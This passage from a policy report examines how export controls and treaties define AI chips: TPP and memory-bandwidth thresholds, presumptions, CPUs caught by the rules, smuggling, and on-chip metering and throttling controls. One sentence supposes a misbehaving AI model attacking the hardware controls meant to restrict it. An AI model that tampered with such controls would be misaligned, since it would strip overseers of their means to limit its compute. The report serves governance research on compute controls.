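The three chips have similar TPP, yet the fastest generates text more than four times as fast as the slowest. If a rule also capped memory bandwidth at 1,000 gigabytes per second, only the L20 and the V100 would pass. Their speeds differ by about one token per second, so the gap between the fastest and slowest permitted chips would shrink by a factor of almost 90.

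Ning and Wentzlaff measured this narrowing across their simulated designs and found that adding architectural limits made the distributions of performance up to 42.4 times narrower than limiting theoretical arithmetic speed alone. When the distribution is narrow, a regulator who knows a chip's ratings can predict how well it will run the workload. The 42.4 figure is the best case, and it measures the spread of performance, not how much slower permitted chips are. The factor depends on the workload and on which designs are compared, as the three hand-picked chips above show.

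A related Princeton study suggests which parts a rule might limit. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani, Wentzlaff and a colleague (2026) simulated an A100 and worsened one feature at a time by a factor of eight. Shrinking the level-2 cache, an on-chip memory that all the cores share, slowed prompt processing by as much as 80 percent and hardly affected generation. Making the same cache respond more slowly reduced generation performance by 80 percent, with almost no loss in prompt processing. A rule could in principle restrict one kind of AI work and spare the other.

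Ning and Wentzlaff also think architectural limits could define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. Companies could then sell these chips freely, and officials would no longer have to judge which market a chip was meant for.

The weakness of this approach is that it ties the law to how present-day GPUs are organized. Groq's 14 nm processor has no external memory, so a cap on memory bandwidth doesn't restrict it. A rule with many architectural limits would also require manufacturers to disclose details they now keep secret, and inspectors would find a cache's response time harder to verify than the number of chips. The January 2026 rule took a modest step toward architectural limits by pairing TPP with total DRAM bandwidth, which a laboratory can test.

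### "And," "or" and the burden of proof

The October 2022 definition covered chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links, so Nvidia escaped it by slowing the links. If the conditions had been joined by "or," the company would have had to reduce both. The same choice arises with TPP and memory bandwidth. This table uses the main TPP threshold of 4,800 and the memory limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second that Reuters reported in 2025:

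| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Both conditions needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 1,008 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| RTX 5090 D | About 4,750 | 1,792 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| V100 | 2,000 | 900 GB/s | Outside | Outside |

If the tests are joined with "or," the rule covers the H20 but also two gaming cards. Each added test closes a loophole and brings in more products that nobody meant to control.

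A rule with several tests is also harder to explain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, writes that the H100 and H200 exceed the TPP threshold by almost ten times. This is correct for the limit of 1,600, which applies to data-center chips with high performance density, but their TPP is 3.3 times the better-known limit of 4,800.

A presumption is another way to cover unforeseen designs. Under an ordinary definition, a chip is outside the rule until someone establishes that it meets the test. The foundry rule of January 2025 reverses this for advanced-node logic chips, which are presumed to be covered until someone shows otherwise. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* attributes the change to Chinese companies' use of shell companies and intermediary design firms to reach foundries such as TSMC. Officials could not list every front company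 or disguised design, but they could require the foundry to treat each order as suspect.

But designers need a way to rebut a presumption, and the rebuttal can fail in the same way as a definition. An approved designer could supply a data sheet for the fixed-weight version of gpt-oss that counts only the weights used for each token. The sheet would give a TPP of 640, and the foundry would have no agreed method for showing that the number was wrong. The presumption helps most when the designer has facts that the foundry lacks, and less when nobody knows how to measure the chip.

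### Keeping a limit current

The notification procedure of October 2023 gives officials 25 days to review chips in a band below the main limit. It can also warn them about new designs before many have shipped. But Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the whole band, with a TPP 1.3 percent under the notification threshold, so the exporter did not have to notify BIS. A wider band would have covered the H20, but it would also have required paperwork for older and weaker products.

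BIS can act faster by letter than by rule. In August 2022, its letters to Nvidia and AMD stopped sales of their best AI chips to China about six weeks before it published the October rule. The government can also withdraw letters quickly. In May 2025, letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens halted exports of chip-design software to China, and the government withdrew the letters in July.

The speed of a letter matters little if officials take a long time to decide to send it. The trade press had the H20's specifications in November 2023, but the letter about it came 17 months later. The A800, Nvidia's answer to the first rule, had been on the market for about 11 months when BIS rewrote the definition.

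A government can also schedule changes in advance, as BIS did when it let the transistor allowance in the foundry rule rise from 30 billion to 40 billion by 2029. Whether a limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The TPP threshold of 4,800 was 30 percent of an H100's rating in 2022, but is now 13 percent of a B200's and 9 percent of a B300's. If the goal is to keep a rival a fixed distance behind, the threshold has become stricter without anyone deciding that it should, and a schedule would raise it. A treaty meant to prevent a particular level of AI ability needs a limit that falls over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

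Every schedule relies on a forecast, and a wrong forecast loosens or tightens the rule on a date that companies can plan for. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold without a forecast, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Ansari notes that the act allows updates to this number but contains no formula for them. The compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a threshold left unchanged for two years would be one-sixteenth as large relative to those runs.

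*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on an institution instead. It gives its technical body a thirty-day power to change definitions. The governing council above that body starts with only two members so that as few parties as possible have to agree on a modification.

Thirty days is short compared with the 11 and 17 months that the United States needed, and with the year or more it takes to design a new die. But a company can switch off part of an existing die at least as quickly, which is how Nvidia had three new products ready within weeks of the October 2023 rule. A new definition also doesn't bring back chips already sold. Inspectors would have to find the owners and persuade them to register equipment that was legal when they bought it.

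States may resist giving a technical body this much power. A government that joined on the understanding that the treaty did not cover its car and phone industries would want a way to appeal if a revised definition included them a month later.

### Processors that cross a limit by accident

A drawback of a broad definition is that it can cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. Designers have added matrix circuits to CPUs because sending data to a separate AI chip takes time and because programmers find a CPU easier to use. Some cloud companies now run AI models on CPUs alone.

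CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chip products, a category that includes CPUs with such circuits. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1, which CSET classes as a CPU, might need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs appeared to fall into the tier that allows notification. BIS probably didn't intend this, because it left CPUs out of its examples for the AI-chip entry but named them in a separate entry for weaker chips.

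CPU makers rarely advertise operations per second, so an exporter has to calculate the rate. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. Running all its cores at their boosted speed of 2.9 gigahertz gives

64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion = 380 trillion operations per second

and a TPP of about 3,040. At the base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, the TPP is about 1,990. The chip's two dies measure roughly 1,526 square millimeters together, so its performance density is 2.0 at the higher speed and 1.3 at the lower one. The first pair of numbers puts the chip in the lower tier, and the second puts it outside the entry. CSET used the boosted speed, which fits the rule's reference to a theoretical maximum, but noted that BIS had not said which speed to use.

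The Xeon's classification also depends on its market. If Intel sold the same silicon only for workstations, its TPP would be too low for the entry to cover it. A manufacturer can therefore change a chip's legal status by changing its name, socket and advertising, and the buyer can still put it in a data center. Ning and Wentzlaff want to replace this market test with one based on architectural features.

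BIS could exempt CPUs, but CSET points out that Chinese companies could then run finished models on them and free their scarce AI chips for training. If BIS keeps the control, Intel and AMD will probably disable the matrix circuits in versions for China. Intel did something similar when it switched off a set of instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first in software and later physically.

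That outcome would serve the rule's purpose, but CSET also warns that Chinese buyers who fear the controls will spread may turn to domestic designers such as Loongson before they have to. China provided 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023. CSET also noted that the warning signs then given to foundries missed most CPUs because they included the presence of HBM, which few CPUs have. The presumption of January 2025 applies with or without HBM, so it doesn't miss CPUs for lacking it.

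### Are imperfect thresholds good enough?

A rule with errors of this kind can still be useful. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible. They discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which are tamper-resistant processors that would accompany AI chips and produce verifiable claims about the chips' past or future use.

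Aarne and Petrie don't expect a definition to cover every useful chip. They accept that some people could get small amounts of computing power outside the system, but argue that this would probably not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models. The parties would monitor the thresholds and renegotiate them, and could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. As evidence that definitions can work, Aarne and Petrie argue that smuggling took over from legally redesigning chips after October 2023. Buyers presumably would not have broken the law if the permitted chips were still good enough.

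The figures for 2024 support only part of this. In July 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was on course to deliver more than a million H20s in China that year. A million H20s have the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those were H100s, the chips redesigned to comply with the rules supplied about as much arithmetic capacity as the smuggled ones. They supplied far more capacity for generating text, because an H20 outperforms an H100 at that task when conversations are long. Tencent says it trained one of its published language models on H20s, so the chips were also of some use for training.

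Aarne and Petrie were writing in April 2025, and later events fit their argument better. That month's letter stopped sales of the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the following three months. Nvidia's next redesign, the RTX 6000D, had much slower memory, and Reuters reported weak demand for it. Once the limits covered both arithmetic and memory, designers had much less room to make a legal chip that buyers wanted.

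Chinese companies also gained access to advanced chips without smuggling or redesign. Huawei obtained between two and three million TSMC dies through Sophgo's orders, which misstated who the customer was. Chinese companies also rented advanced chips in Malaysia and Singapore, where the hardware met every definition and stayed with its lawful owner. A better definition of an AI chip would not have stopped either practice. The government responded to the Sophgo orders by imposing duties on foundries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the chips going to Malaysia and Singapore, but BIS never enforced it, and a limit on renting came only with the rule of November 2026.

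The January 2026 policy on the H200 is harder to fit into the argument, because the US definition still covered that chip and officials decided to consider selling it anyway. Aarne and Petrie's defense is about whether a line can separate AI chips from others, and the experience with the H20 is mildly encouraging on that question. The 2023 line failed for inference, but a second measurement largely fixed it. However, the fix took 17 months, and a treaty meant to stop a dangerous training run might need one sooner.

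### Controls built into the chip

Another approach allows the sale of powerful chips but controls how their owners use them. Ansari describes three ways to build a meter for this purpose into the hardware.

James Petrie has proposed scattering small security blocks across the die, each of which disables essential circuits when a usage allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. The blocks are redundant but physically exposed. A flexHEG concentrates the function in one guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option adapts the H100's existing counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Nvidia designed these to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest defense against an owner who wants to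 cheat.

Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and has no working prototype. Ma and Forzani's design is narrower and has so far run only in simulation. It slows a running chip by restricting its caches and on-chip memory, using fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage circuits. Performance settles at the new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Ma and Forzani contrast this with export controls, which cap a chip's performance permanently and leave it unable to run the most advanced models even for a trusted user. They assume that no attacker can alter the hardware, which is reasonable if the attacker is a misbehaving AI model but much less so if it is a government with its own chip laboratories.

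Inspectors would have to check that factories really installed the controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand:

chance of catching at least one bad device = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of compromised devices. Sampling would catch a batch of 1,000 devices 63 percent of the time, but a batch of 16 only 1.6 percent of the time. It is therefore a check on large-scale cheating, and other safeguards would have to deal with someone who needs only a few chips to run a stolen model.

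Built-in controls still require a definition of which chips are covered, though an overly broad one does less harm because owners can use covered chips for permitted work. Without a definition, a developer could build a large cluster from legal chips that have no guarantee processor, including chips made before the requirement. Aarne and Petrie would have the international body that runs their system decide which chips are relevant to AI. Their exemption for consumer cards also needs a boundary, and the RTX 4090s that Chinese workshops rebuilt for servers would be close to it.

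A meter's designers also have to decide what it should count. For a conventional GPU, they can use multiply-accumulates. For a chip that looks up stored answers or has a model built into its wiring, they would first have to decide how to count operations, which the definition of TPP doesn't specify.
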